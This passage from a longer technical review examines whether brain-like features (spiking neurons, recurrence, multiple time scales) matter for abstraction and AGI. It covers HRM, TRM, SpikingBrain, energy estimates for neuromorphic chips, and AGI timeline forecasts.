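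Darlow and colleagues reported that the machine did better than an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, at finding routes through mazes and at deciding whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of negative values. It could also handle mazes larger than those in its training set by applying its route-finding repeatedly. However, it differs from an LSTM in several ways, including the separate function each unit applies to its recent history, so the comparison shows that the whole design works but not how much the timing code contributes.

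In *Constraint Breeds Generalization*, Chen (2025) makes a more direct claim about abstraction, arguing that a system that steadily loses information over time has to keep what is stable and drop passing detail. In Chen's spiking networks, each unit keeps a fraction β of its voltage from one step to the next. After ten steps, about a thousandth of an input remains if β is 0.5, and about a third if β is 0.9. If β is 1, the unit doesn't leak.

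Chen first tested this on handwritten digits. He used each input value as the starting point of a simulated oscillator and fed the oscillator's path to the network. Spiking networks trained on paths with mild friction could also recognize digits from paths with very different amounts of friction. LSTMs and simple recurrent networks mostly failed outside the setting they were trained on.

He then trained networks to balance a pole on a cart and to land a simulated spacecraft, and tested them without further training under much harder physical conditions:

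| Network | Score on the hardest pole task | Score on the hardest landing task |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, feedforward | 60 | 59 |
| Conventional, LSTM | 127 | 27 |
| Spiking, β = 0.5 | 182 | 121 |
| Spiking, β = 0.9 | 177 | 96 |
| Spiking, β = 1 (no leak) | 186 | 125 |

The spiking networks clearly adapted better than these two conventional ones. But the scores do not support crediting the leak, because the networks without a leak had the highest averages on both hard tasks. Chen prefers a β of 0.5 because he ranks networks by how far their scores fall from the easy to the harder conditions. By that measure, a β of 0.5 leads by 0.1 points on the pole task and by about 8 on the landing task, where scores varied by about 20 points between runs.

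Other differences could explain the spiking networks' advantage. They took between 850 and 2,500 attempts to learn the pole task, while the conventional networks took 100 or fewer, so the spiking networks may have benefited from more practice. With oscillator inputs and enough training, a feedforward conventional network's score under the hardest conditions of the pole task also rose, from 35 to 81, while the spiking network reached 126. These figures suggest that static networks benefit from such inputs, but less than spiking networks do, whereas Chen writes that static networks fail to benefit.

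### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

The clearest test of brain-like dynamics began with *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduced HRM, a network based on the observation that higher brain areas work more slowly than lower ones and guide them. HRM has a slow module for abstract planning and a fast module for detailed calculation. The fast module updates its state several times, then the slow module uses the result to update once, which gives the fast module a new context.

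In one setting, the network makes two fast updates before each slow one and goes through this cycle twice before producing an answer. It then feeds both states back in and repeats the whole pass up to 16 times, for a total of up to 96 module updates per puzzle. Wang and colleagues compared the two modules to slow and fast brain waves but noted that the modules do not correspond to specific frequencies in the brain.

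HRM has only 27 million parameters. It trained on about 1,000 examples of each type of puzzle, and for some types the researchers created more by altering those examples. It scored 40.3 percent on the public version of ARC-AGI-1, the abstraction puzzles described earlier. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5 percent, and a transformer the same size as HRM that gave its answer directly scored 21 percent.

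Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with mouse brains. They measured how many dimensions the activity in each module effectively used, and found about 90 in the slow module and 30 in the fast one. The ratio of 3 was close to the 2.25 that other researchers found between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex. An untrained HRM showed no such difference between its modules. Wang and colleagues say that this evidence is correlational, so it does not show that the network needed the difference to solve puzzles.

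#### What carried the gain

The ARC Prize Foundation tested HRM on non-public puzzles. HRM scored 32 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2, according to the foundation's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. The foundation called the first score impressive for such a small model but did not consider the second meaningful progress.

It then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept everything else, including the repeated passes. The transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM, although nobody had tuned its settings. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining gap. The earlier comparison, with a transformer that scored 21 percent, overstated the benefit of the hierarchy, because HRM differed from that transformer in its repeated passes as well as its modules.

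The passes made a much larger difference. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. ARC Prize also found that the passes mattered most during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a network trained with one. Much of the benefit therefore came from training the network to improve an existing answer, even when it made only one pass in testing.

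The way HRM learns also limits what we can conclude about abstraction from its score. It trains on a puzzle's worked examples beforehand and learns to connect their rule with an identification code for that puzzle, but it never receives the examples as input together with the test grid. It therefore cannot attempt a puzzle whose code it has not trained on. When ARC Prize trained it only on the worked examples of the test puzzles, it still scored 31 percent, compared with 41 percent for the full training set. HRM does infer rules from a few examples, but by adjusting its weights for each puzzle in advance, whereas a person can work out a new puzzle's rule on the spot.

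#### A smaller network without the brain analogy

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) removed most of the features of HRM that Wang and colleagues had justified with biology. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has a single two-layer network. It keeps two lists of numbers, one for its current answer and one for its working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats. The version that did best on ARC puzzles has 7 million parameters. It scored 44.6 percent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, while HRM scored 40.3 and 5.0 percent. ARC Prize gave TRM first place in its 2025 paper awards.

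TRM still depends on a puzzle's identification code. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that replacing the code with a blank or random one reduced TRM's score to zero. About 11 points of TRM's score came from solving 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and choosing the final answer by vote.

Jolicoeur-Martineau tested the parts of the design on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus with 1,000 puzzles for training:

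| Network | Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
| HRM | 55.0% |
| TRM | 87.4% |
| TRM with separate fast and slow networks | 82.4% |
| TRM with seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| TRM with one state | 71.9% |
| TRM trained with HRM's learning shortcut | 56.5% |

The last row fits the brain analogy least well. Training a network on a sequence of updates usually involves tracing the error back through all of them to calculate how each one affected it. HRM traces the error back only through the final update of each module, which saves memory and which Wang and colleagues consider closer to what a brain could do. TRM traces it back through a full cycle of updates. This less brain-like method accounted for 31 points, far more than any other change in the table.

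Other researchers reached similar conclusions about the hierarchy. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) notes that analyses of HRM attribute its gains largely to recurrence. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) treats the two modules as inessential and uses other changes to raise HRM's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 54.5 to 96.9 percent.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) compared HRM with two transformers that repeatedly updated a single state. All three steadily corrected their Sudoku answers over 16 passes, and one of the transformers solved slightly more puzzles than HRM. A transformer that made only one pass left more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong.

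They also tested whether the slow module acts as a planner and the fast one as its assistant. On Sudokus, stopping the slow module's updates after the first pass reduced the share of correct cells by 9 points, while stopping the fast module's had almost no effect. On mazes, the fast state mattered more in the middle of the process. Replacing it with the fast state from a different maze from the fourth pass onward destroyed about half of the valid routes, while replacing the slow state had little effect until the end. The roles the two modules learn in training therefore depend on the task.

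#### Why several time scales may still help

The failure of the two-module design does not mean that slow and fast activity are useless. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, replaced TRM's two states with one whose components change at different speeds. Each component mixes the network's latest output into its old value:

$$s_{\text{new}} = (1-a)\,s + a \times \text{output}$$

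For the fastest components, *a* is 1, so they keep only the latest output. For the slowest, *a* is 1/49, so an output keeps 54 percent of its original influence after 30 further updates. The rule resembles the leak in a spiking neuron, but the network sends no spikes. The network's answer comes only from the slower half of the components.

With every *a* set to 1, the network solved 99 percent of its training Sudokus but only 55.0 percent of new ones. Giving all components the same slower rate raised accuracy on new puzzles to 81.9 percent, and using a range of rates raised it to 91.2 percent. Averaging thus reduced overfitting, and having several time scales helped further. The same network scored 50.0 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a little better than TRM.

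This is the best evidence here for a specific brain-like feature, since the comparison changed only the network's time scales. But the ablation used only Sudokus and a very small training set, where overfitting is a severe problem, and a network with more data might need less protection from it. Feedback also helped when the trained network ran for longer. With 64 passes instead of 16, it solved 96.7 percent of the Sudokus. The network has no oscillating units, so solving very hard Sudokus does not require those either.

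### Feedback through written reasoning

HRM's designers had a good reason for wanting feedback, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and can therefore do only a fixed number of operations in sequence before it produces a token. Wang and colleagues found that an eight-layer transformer solved none of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles after training on 1,000 examples, and 16.9 percent after training on 3.8 million. Adding layers helped, but making them wider did not.

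A language model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning. To decide whether the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1 contains an odd number of 1s, it can write "odd, odd, even, odd", working out each word from the previous word and the next digit. A sequence of a thousand digits takes a thousand easy steps. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved, under certain assumptions about the transformer, that the number of steps it writes determines which problems it can solve. If that number can grow moderately with the length of the input, a transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a moderately growing number of steps.

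Al Mubasher and Awad count a transformer generating text among the models one can interpret as recurrent. The growing text acts as its state. In this sense the transformer already has feedback, although its designers did not copy the idea from the brain.

The feedback is narrower than in a brain or in HRM. A choice among 50,000 tokens can carry at most about 16 bits. The model also stores intermediate results for earlier tokens and can use them later, but this information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. A conclusion in the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as output tokens. HRM can feed back its whole internal state, which contains hundreds of numbers for each cell of a puzzle.

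Wang and colleagues call written reasoning "a crutch", because it is slow, needs a lot of training data and can go wrong after a single bad step. The three language models they tested solved none of the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, but these were general systems from early 2025, while HRM had been trained specifically on Sudokus. GPT-5.6 Sol has since scored 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-2, where the small recursive networks described above reached at most 8.3 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol is far larger and had far more training, so we can't tell from these scores which kind of feedback is more efficient. But if it is a transformer that reasons in text, as seems likely, then written feedback can support a high score on these puzzles without separate fast and slow modules.

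Engineers can also make feedback carry more information without copying a brain. Rodrigues and Kang describe a language model called Coconut that feeds its internal state back as its next input instead of choosing a word. Researchers could test whether feeding back words limits abstraction by training the same model both ways, with the same data and computation, and comparing the results on new puzzles.

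Written reasoning is least suitable for the kind of control van Gelder had in mind. A model that writes 100 tokens a second and needs 500 tokens to choose an action takes five seconds, which is too slow to keep a pole balanced. A small, fast controller could balance the pole while the model makes slower decisions. That arrangement has two time scales, but the controller can be an ordinary program.

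## How trained spiking networks perform at scale

The expressivity theorems apply to spiking networks whose weights and delays are already well chosen. In practice, engineers have to find those settings by training, and spikes interfere with the training method that works for conventional networks. They have found ways around this, and some spiking networks are now nearly as accurate as conventional ones. It is harder to establish whether they also save energy.

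### Training through a threshold

Gradient descent can't train spiking neurons directly, because a slight change in voltage usually doesn't change whether a neuron fires. The gradient is therefore zero at almost every voltage, and it is undefined at the threshold, where the output jumps.

Some learning rules avoid gradients. One strengthens a connection when its spike arrives just before the receiving neuron fires and weakens it when the spike arrives just after. According to *Brain-inspired AI for Edge Intelligence*, such rules worked in shallow networks but performed poorly in deep ones. Most large spiking networks are now trained with surrogate gradients or converted from conventional networks.

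#### Surrogate gradients

The smooth slope of a surrogate gradient replaces the jump at the threshold θ only while the training program traces the error backward. The network still runs forward with ordinary spikes. One common choice of slope is:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{1}{(1 + k\,|v-\theta|)^2}$$

If *k* is 5 and the threshold is 1, the slope is 0.25 at a voltage of 0.8 and 0.03 at a voltage of 0. Training therefore mostly adjusts neurons that nearly fired or barely fired.

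The slope is that of a smoother network than the one that runs, so some weight changes will be in the wrong direction. The error signal can also fade. Multiplying it by ten slopes of 0.25 shrinks it to about a millionth of its size, unless large weights compensate.

The training program has to store what happened at every time step until it traces the error back, and *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* (2023) notes that this limits training to short stretches of time. The steps also have to run in order, because a neuron's voltage depends on whether it has just fired. A transformer can process all 8,000 tokens of a training text in parallel, while a spiking neuron that carried its voltage from token to token would need 8,000 steps in a row.

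#### Conversion

Engineers can instead train a conventional network and then convert each activation into a number of spikes. To represent an activation of 0.4, a spiking neuron without a leak can receive 0.4 units of input at each of five steps and fire whenever its voltage reaches 1. Its voltage rises to 0.4, 0.8 and then 1.2, so it fires and the voltage drops by 1 to 0.2. The next two inputs raise the voltage to 0.6 and then 1.0, and the neuron fires again. It has fired twice in five steps, and this rate of 0.4 spikes per step represents the original activation.

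An activation of 0.45 would also give two spikes, so the difference is lost. Over *T* steps the spike count can take only *T* + 1 values. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) proves that a conventional unit with its output rounded to a few bits (three bits for five steps) can exactly match a simple spiking neuron of this kind.

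Converted networks use only the number of spikes and ignore their timing, so they can't show what a temporal code might add. Greater precision also takes more time steps, and someone must first train a conventional network that has the skill.

### Recognizing images

Spiking transformers send spikes between their layers and usually leave out the step that turns attention scores into proportions. They are often tested on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. In *STEP*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) retrained two of these networks with the same training script. Spikformer classified 73.7 percent of images correctly, and a compact version of QKFormer 73.9 percent.

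The 2024 QKFormer paper reported 85.65 percent for a version with 65 million parameters. Shen and colleagues attributed their lower score to using the compact version and leaving out model-specific optimizations. Man Yao and colleagues have since reported 86.2 percent for a spike-driven transformer with 173 million parameters. A conventional vision transformer with about 300 million parameters reached 85.9 percent in 2021. Spiking networks can evidently reach this range, but the training methods differed too much to measure the effect of spikes alone.

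Yan and colleagues made a more closely matched comparison. They paired RepVGG, a conventional network, using rounded activations, with a spiking version that ran for ten steps. On ImageNet the two scored 78.27 and 78.23 percent. Another pair, tested on small photographs in 100 categories with only three steps, scored 69.2 percent without spikes and 67.5 percent with them. In these comparisons, spikes caused little loss of accuracy and no clear improvement.

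Goodman expected spikes to help most on tasks where time matters, so tests on still images may miss any benefit. But Shen and colleagues conclude that current spiking transformers model time weakly and depend heavily on the conventional image filters in their first layers.

With richer neurons, whose leak was adjusted during training, Spikformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 95.1 to 96.1 percent, and two related networks gained 0.1 and 0.7 percentage points. Every model used the same random seed, so chance could explain differences this small.

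### The SpikingBrain language models

The largest networks described as spiking are language models. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-7B, a conventional transformer already trained on 18 trillion tokens. They replaced most of its attention with forms that need less computation, some of which look only at recent text while others compress earlier text into a memory of fixed size. They then trained it on about 150 billion more tokens. The two resulting models have 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, and the larger one uses about 12 billion of its parameters for each token.

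Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpikingBrain2.0*, converted Qwen3-4B-Instruct in a similar way into a model with 5 billion parameters, this time with only 14 billion further tokens. Both papers give scores before and after adding spikes:

| | SpikingBrain-7B | SpikingBrain-76B | SpikingBrain2.0-5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training, in tokens | about 150 billion | about 160 billion | 14 billion |
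| MMLU score of the original transformer | 74.2 | 75.3 | 72.5 |
| MMLU score after conversion, without spikes | 65.8 | 73.6 | 69.1 |
| Average over several tests, without spikes | 70.0 | 73.0 | 63.9 |
| Average over the same tests, with spikes | 68.8 | 71.3 | 63.5 |

MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The averages in the two papers cover different tests, so they are comparable only within a column. When the models ran with spikes, about 69 percent of the possible spike slots were empty in SpikingBrain-7B and 64 percent in SpikingBrain2.0.

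Most of the lost accuracy came before the spikes. Converting SpikingBrain-7B cost 8.4 points on MMLU, while adding spikes cost 1.2 points on average. The models' greater speed doesn't come from spikes either. SpikingBrain-7B began answering a prompt of a million tokens 26.5 times sooner than Qwen2.5 because of its cheaper attention. (The figure of over 100 times for four million tokens relies on an extrapolation of Qwen's time.)

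Pan and colleagues also stress that they used less than 2 percent of the data needed to train a comparable model from scratch. That saves data for anyone converting an existing model, but the figure excludes the 18 trillion tokens used to train the starting network.

#### How the spikes work

SpikingBrain's neurons are much simpler than leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neurons. The model sets a threshold by dividing the average size of a group of activations by an adjustable constant. It then divides each activation by this threshold and rounds the result to a whole number.

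For example, the activations 0.2, −0.1, 1.5 and 0.6 have an average size of 0.6. If the constant is 2, the threshold is 0.3 and the spike counts are 1, 0, 5 and 2. A compact code writes each count in binary. The number 5 is 101, so the neuron spikes in the first and third steps, and the third-step spike counts four times as much as the first. Negative numbers use negative spikes.

These neurons have no leak and carry no voltage from one token to the next. During training, the program uses whole numbers instead of spikes and computes the gradient as if no rounding had occurred.

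This simplicity is deliberate. According to the first paper, leaks and resets make training more complicated and less stable, and a fixed threshold leaves many neurons silent or overactive. The second calls conventional spiking neurons "poorly suited to large-scale training" because large models need precise signals and parallel computation.

#### What these models show about the need for spikes

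SpikingBrain2.0 treats its spike sequences as mathematically equivalent to whole numbers, and its accuracy table lists the spiking version as an 8-bit integer model. An ordinary graphics processor running the integer version gets the same answers without spikes, so these models can't show that any ability requires them. If anything, they are evidence against a need for spikes of this kind.

These models' weaknesses aren't evidence against other kinds of spiking network, because the models have no precise spike timing, leak or local learning rule, features that many advocates consider important. The spikes also replace only the numbers that enter the models' large weight matrices, and the rest of each model is conventional.

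### Additions and multiplications

Efficiency is the best argument for spikes, and it starts with arithmetic. A conventional connection multiplies an activation by a weight and adds the result to a sum. A spiking connection only has to add its weight, but it has to do so for every spike. Let *n* be the average number of spikes per input, and γ (gamma) the share of activations that a conventional chip can skip because they are zero. The spiking network uses less energy on arithmetic if:

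$$n \times E_{\text{add}} < (1-\gamma) \times E_{\text{multiply-and-add}}$$

Pan and colleagues put the energy of an 8-bit addition at 0.03 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that of an 8-bit multiplication with addition at 0.23. A spiking chip does one addition per spike, so it would use as much energy as a conventional chip that skips no operations if it averaged 7.7 spikes per input. SpikingBrain-7B averages 1.13, which take 0.034 picojoules, about a seventh of the energy of a multiplication with addition.

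The estimated efficiency depends heavily on what the spiking network is compared with. The same network appears 44 times more efficient when compared with 16-bit multiplication, which uses 1.5 picojoules. The break-even point falls to 1.5 spikes and most of the advantage disappears when the comparison is with an 8-bit network that can skip 80 percent of its activations. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate assumes idealized hardware.

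### Moving the data

Moving a number usually takes more energy than adding it. In Yan and colleagues' model, an addition takes 0.054 picojoules, while sending one spike to a neighbouring core of a neuromorphic chip takes about 3 picojoules. Each spike travels separately and needs its own address, whereas a conventional chip can send numbers in a steady stream for about 0.25 picojoules per bit.

By these figures, moving an 8-bit number takes 2 picojoules and moving SpikingBrain-7B's 1.13 spikes takes 3.4. With arithmetic included, the totals are about 2.2 picojoules for the conventional network and 3.4 for the spiking one, which reverses the spiking network's advantage. The comparison is rough because the estimates for arithmetic and transport come from different generations of chip.

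Designers can avoid the problem by sending whole numbers between cores and turning them into spikes just before the arithmetic, as SpikingBrain2.0's proposed circuit does. In a simulation of its logic gates, the circuit used 317 milliwatts at 500 megahertz, compared with 593 for an 8-bit circuit, and took up 71 percent less area. Nobody had measured it on a finished chip. The circuit also handles each number one bit at a time, and halving the power saves no energy if the calculation takes twice as long.

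Neurons in networks that count spikes may have to fire very rarely for the network to save energy. When the spiking network runs for five time steps, its conventional counterpart sends 3-bit numbers, which take 0.75 picojoules each. A spike takes 3 picojoules, so for transport alone the two networks use equal energy at a quarter of a spike per input. Yan and colleagues' full calculation also includes weights, arithmetic and voltage updates. It shows that a typical large layer saves energy only if each neuron fires in fewer than 5.7 percent of the steps, or fewer than 0.285 spikes over all five.

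They then measured how often neurons fired in an image network and its spiking counterpart, using CIFAR-10, and put the results into their energy model:

| Time steps | Accuracy without spikes | Accuracy with spikes | Steps in which a neuron fires | Spiking energy ÷ conventional energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81.7% | 82.1% | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 92.2% | 91.8% | 7.1% | 1.41 |
| 7 | 93.1% | 93.1% | 8.2% | 2.24 |
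| 8 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 8.5% | 1.97 |

The spiking network used less energy than the conventional one only with three steps, and both networks were then about ten points less accurate than with five. The energy ratio shifted slightly in the spiking network's favor at eight steps because the conventional network then needed a fourth bit.

A spiking network's advantage also depends on the chip's layout and how it is used. If spikes travel only a short distance, the network can be more active and still keep that advantage. It loses the advantage when a chip processes 64 inputs together, because a conventional chip can then load each weight once and use it 64 times. Spiking networks therefore suit a small device that handles one input at a time better than a data centre that serves many users at once.

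*Joint A-SNN* (2023) gives a more favourable estimate, in which its spiking network used slightly more energy to move data but less energy overall. *Sustainable AI* (2025) cautions that spiking models differ in how much energy they can save, and that conventional chips already reuse data and skip unnecessary multiplications. Shen and colleagues found that conventional transformers with rounded numbers may be at least as efficient as spiking ones.

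Graphics processors are poorly suited to spikes because they are built to do the same operation on large blocks of numbers at once. *Brain-inspired AI for Edge Intelligence* points out that fetching one weight for a single spike can make the processor load a whole block of memory. The expected savings are then lost, which the paper calls a "Deployment Paradox".

### Measurements on chips

Measured results depend strongly on the task. *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* reports energy savings of up to a thousandfold. One of its sources, a 2021 survey by Mike Davies and colleagues of results on Intel's Loihi chip, found that conventional feedforward networks gained little or nothing from running on it. But networks that used feedback, precise spike timing and sparse activity did certain computations with orders of magnitude less time and energy.

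Energy savings are possible on small tasks too. In 2019 Peter Blouw and colleagues used a two-layer network on Loihi to detect a single spoken phrase. It matched the accuracy of the same kind of network on a standard processor, a graphics processor and two low-power devices, and used less energy per decision. The comparison counted only the energy each chip used beyond what it uses when idle.

The results for language models are more recent and more modest. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a 370-million-parameter language model to Loihi 2, a newer version of the chip. In preliminary results, it ran up to three times as fast as transformers on a small graphics processor and used half the energy. But the model also replaced matrix multiplication with simpler operations, and messages on Loihi 2 can carry whole numbers, so these results don't isolate the effect of all-or-none spikes.

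IBM's NorthPole chip saves energy through a brain-inspired layout that places memory beside computation, but it runs conventional networks without spikes. In 2023 Dharmendra Modha and colleagues reported that it processed 25 times as many images per joule as a graphics processor made with comparable technology.

#### Fewer than 0.3 spikes per neuron

In a 2024 paper, Ana Stanojevic and colleagues brought the number of spikes close to the level that Yan's calculation requires. They used a temporal code in which each neuron fires at most once and the time of its spike encodes the value. Firing times change smoothly with the weights, as in Maass's formula, so training can use the true gradient instead of a surrogate.

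Earlier deep networks of this type were hard to train because their gradients often vanished or exploded. Stanojevic and colleagues solved this by setting a fixed slope for the voltage as it reaches the threshold. The spiking network then learns in exactly the same way as a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs). It matched the accuracy of conventional networks on several image datasets with fewer than 0.3 spikes per neuron.

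Sending 0.3 spikes at 3 picojoules each would take 0.9 picojoules, compared with 2 for an 8-bit number. This makes single-spike codes a more promising way to save energy than counting spikes. However, the result came from simulations, and a real chip would also have to deliver each spike at the right moment. The spiking network matches a conventional one exactly, which is also evidence against the idea that spikes give such networks new abilities.

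### Reasoning and unequal investment

None of the spiking systems described above has beaten a closely matched conventional network at abstraction or reasoning in a test that isolates the effect of spikes. Chen's spiking networks adapted better than conventional ones to changes in a balancing task, but the spiking networks also had far more practice.

SpikingBrain2.0 outscored the base version of Qwen3-4B by 65.9 to 62.1 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. But the model tested did not yet have spikes, and it had started from a version of Qwen with extra training in following instructions. When both models had been trained to reason step by step, Qwen led by 72.8 to 69.2.

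The gap was much wider in competition mathematics. Qwen's reasoning model solved 77 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME. The reasoning version of SpikingBrain2.0 solved a third, and a version that had also learned from the Qwen model solved 47 percent. Pan and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of equally difficult problems in their training data. These scores also appear to come from models without spikes, and if so, spikes can't explain the gap.

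Unequal investment affects comparisons between spiking and conventional networks. QKFormer's published and reproduced scores on ImageNet differ by almost 12 points, and much of that gap is probably due to the model's size and tuning. Companies have also spent years building chips, software and training methods for conventional networks.

But using spikes accounts for some of the difference in investment. The spiking transformers that Shen and colleagues tested on ImageNet ran for four time steps per image, so an ordinary processor would have to do most of the computation four times. Such a network would train on far fewer images with the same amount of computation, or need more computation to train on the same data. Researchers should compare networks using equal computation if they want to know how efficient spikes are, and equal data if they want to know what spiking networks can learn.

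A fair test of whether abstraction needs spikes would be to train two otherwise identical networks from scratch on the same puzzles, one whose units send spikes and one whose units pass on their voltages as ordinary numbers.

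## What this does to the case for AGI

Someone who thinks machines need spikes, noise or brain-like dynamics may go on to conclude that AGI is far away. In full, the argument runs:

1. General intelligence needs a certain ingredient.
2. Current AI systems lack it.
3. Scaling up these systems will not supply it.
4. Therefore scaling will not produce AGI.
5. Nobody can supply the ingredient soon, or perhaps ever.
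6. Therefore AGI is distant or impossible.

*Thinking Beyond Tokens* takes the first four steps of the argument, but about ingredients other than spikes. It argues that language models lack grounded understanding, causal reasoning, memory and goal-directed behaviour, and that adding parameters cannot fix these limits because they are "architectural, not parametric". It does not take the last two steps, and much of the paper surveys ways to add what is missing.

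### Testing the steps

The ingredient can be an ability, such as remembering last week's instructions, or a mechanism, such as spikes. Premise 1 is much easier to defend when the ingredient is an ability. Most office jobs require people to remember instructions, so a system that can't do this does not match people across most cognitive tasks. If the ingredient is a mechanism, a defender must also show that nothing else can provide the ability, and the theorems and experiments described so far do not show this for spikes, noise or oscillation.

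Premise 2 is true of spikes, as far as outsiders can tell. It is false of noise, because current systems use pseudorandom numbers in training and usually when they pick tokens. It is only partly true of feedback, because a transformer keeps adding to its text and rereading it, so the text acts as its state. Some AI agents also save notes in files and read them later. In an interview with Poggio Lab, a research group at MIT, the Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas compared this to a person with memory problems relying on a notebook.

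Premise 3 is true of spikes as a mechanism, since adding layers to a transformer will not make it send spikes. But abilities can appear unexpectedly with scale. In 2015 Agüera y Arcas's team was working on next-word prediction for phone keyboards, and he knew of nobody who claimed that this would lead to general intelligence. He assumed general intelligence would take some special structure, such as semantic pointers, the kind of code used in the spiking model Spaun. By 2021 Google's language model LaMDA could write short programs that were not in its training data and explain why a joke was funny, which he attributes to scale.

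Scaling has also disappointed people. Agüera y Arcas recalls a hope that longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) would become long-term memory. The largest windows can now hold roughly all of *The Lord of the Rings*, but models still do worse in long sessions because instructions the user has cancelled remain in the text.

If Premises 1 to 3 are true of some ingredient, scaling alone will not produce AGI. But AI companies also change how models learn, store information and use tools, so a company could reach AGI with a descendant of today's systems even if Step 4 is correct.

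How far away AGI is depends on premise 5, and the evidence for that premise is mixed. Engineers have added some ingredients quickly. In 2023 researchers gave GPT-4 a procedure called Tree of Thoughts, in which the model proposes several next steps, judges them and backs up when one fails. According to *Thinking Beyond Tokens*, this raised its success rate on a combinatorial puzzle from 4 to 74 percent without retraining.

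Features taken from the brain can take much longer to apply to AI. Jeff Hawkins started Numenta in 2005 to work out how the brain's cortex operates and use the results in AI. Its chief technology officer, Subutai Ahmad, says in Microsoft Research's *Will machines ever be intelligent?* that nobody there expected it to take so long.

A need for spikes would not make AGI impossible, because ordinary computers can run spiking networks. How much it would delay AGI depends on the kind of spikes intelligence needs. Simple spikes are already available, and SpikingBrain2.0 needed only 14 billion tokens of further training to use them. If intelligence depends on precise spike timing and a learning rule that nobody has found, the search for that rule could take decades.

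AI systems could also shorten the search. Suppose people would need 20 more years to find the ingredient at their present pace, but after five years AI tools make them three times as fast. The remaining 15 years of work would then take five, and the whole search would take ten. The tools would not have to be generally intelligent. They could write thousands of small networks with different neurons and learning rules, test them on the same puzzles and report which did best. They would help less if most of the time goes into large training runs or recordings from living brains, or if the missing ingredient is what allows people to have original scientific ideas.

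### An example with invented probabilities

The probabilities in this example are invented. They show how a belief about spikes affects a forecast, and they are not estimates.

Let *p* be the probability that AGI needs spikes. If it doesn't, suppose the chance of AGI by 2040 is 60 percent. If it does, engineers first have to make the right kind of spiking network work at scale, which has a 25 percent chance of happening in time. They then have a 50 percent chance of solving everything else by 2040. Multiplying these gives 12.5 percent, so the overall chance is:

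$$P(\text{AGI by 2040}) = (1-p)\times 0.6 + p\times 0.125$$

The last column below shows what happens if the chance of getting spikes to work in time is 80 percent instead of 25:

| Probability that AGI needs spikes | AGI by 2040, if spikes are hard to add | AGI by 2040, if spikes are easy to add |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | 59% |
| 50% | 36% | 50% |
| 95% | 15% | 41% |

Someone who is almost certain that AGI needs spikes can therefore still give AGI a 41 percent chance of arriving by 2040. The question hardly affects the forecast of someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AGI needs spikes. Even if engineers had no chance of getting spikes to work in time, that person's forecast would only fall from 60 to 57 percent.

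New evidence changes *p*. Suppose someone starts at 50 percent, and then a conventional network does very well on a new test of abstraction. They think this result had a 90 percent chance of happening if AGI doesn't need spikes. If AGI does need them, they put the chance at 30 percent, because a network might pass the test without being generally intelligent. By Bayes' rule, the new value of *p* is:

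$$\frac{0.5\times 0.3}{0.5\times 0.3+0.5\times 0.9}=0.25$$

If spikes are hard to add, the chance of AGI by 2040 rises from 36 to 48 percent. The result might also be a reason to raise the original 60 percent, which this calculation leaves unchanged.

### What researchers thought in 2022 and 2025

In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers. Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. The interviews described AGI roughly as a system with the cognitive abilities to replace people in all current jobs. According to the project's summary, *Interviews*, 75 percent said at some point that humanity would eventually build it. Their dates varied widely:

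| Expected arrival | Share of those who expected AGI |
|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 32% |
| In 50 to 200 years | 40% |
| After more than 200 years | 18% |
| Very wide range | 28% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because some people gave more than one answer. About 23 people, or a quarter of those interviewed, mentioned a date within 50 years.

Another 22 percent thought AGI would never happen, most often because they did not see how current progress in AI could lead to it. This is an informal version of the argument from a missing ingredient, and its strength depends on the state of AI when someone makes it. In these interviews, the interviewer's example of an advanced system was GPT-3.

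One of the 97 was a computational neuroscientist, interviewed anonymously in *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22*. They put AGI "50 plus years" away but said it was too distant to estimate well. They thought the methods of the time were very unlikely to be enough, and expected that general intelligence would first require embodied agents that learn and perceive at the same time.

The neuroscientist was interested in brain-like hardware for practical reasons. Image recognition had succeeded largely because developers could train many units in parallel, and neuromorphic chips seemed the easiest way to take this further. They could also learn in real time and use less energy. The neuroscientist did not say that machines need spikes, and acknowledged that, as far as they knew, neuromorphic hardware had not yet done anything revolutionary. Their most basic worry was that nobody understood what trained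 networks were doing.

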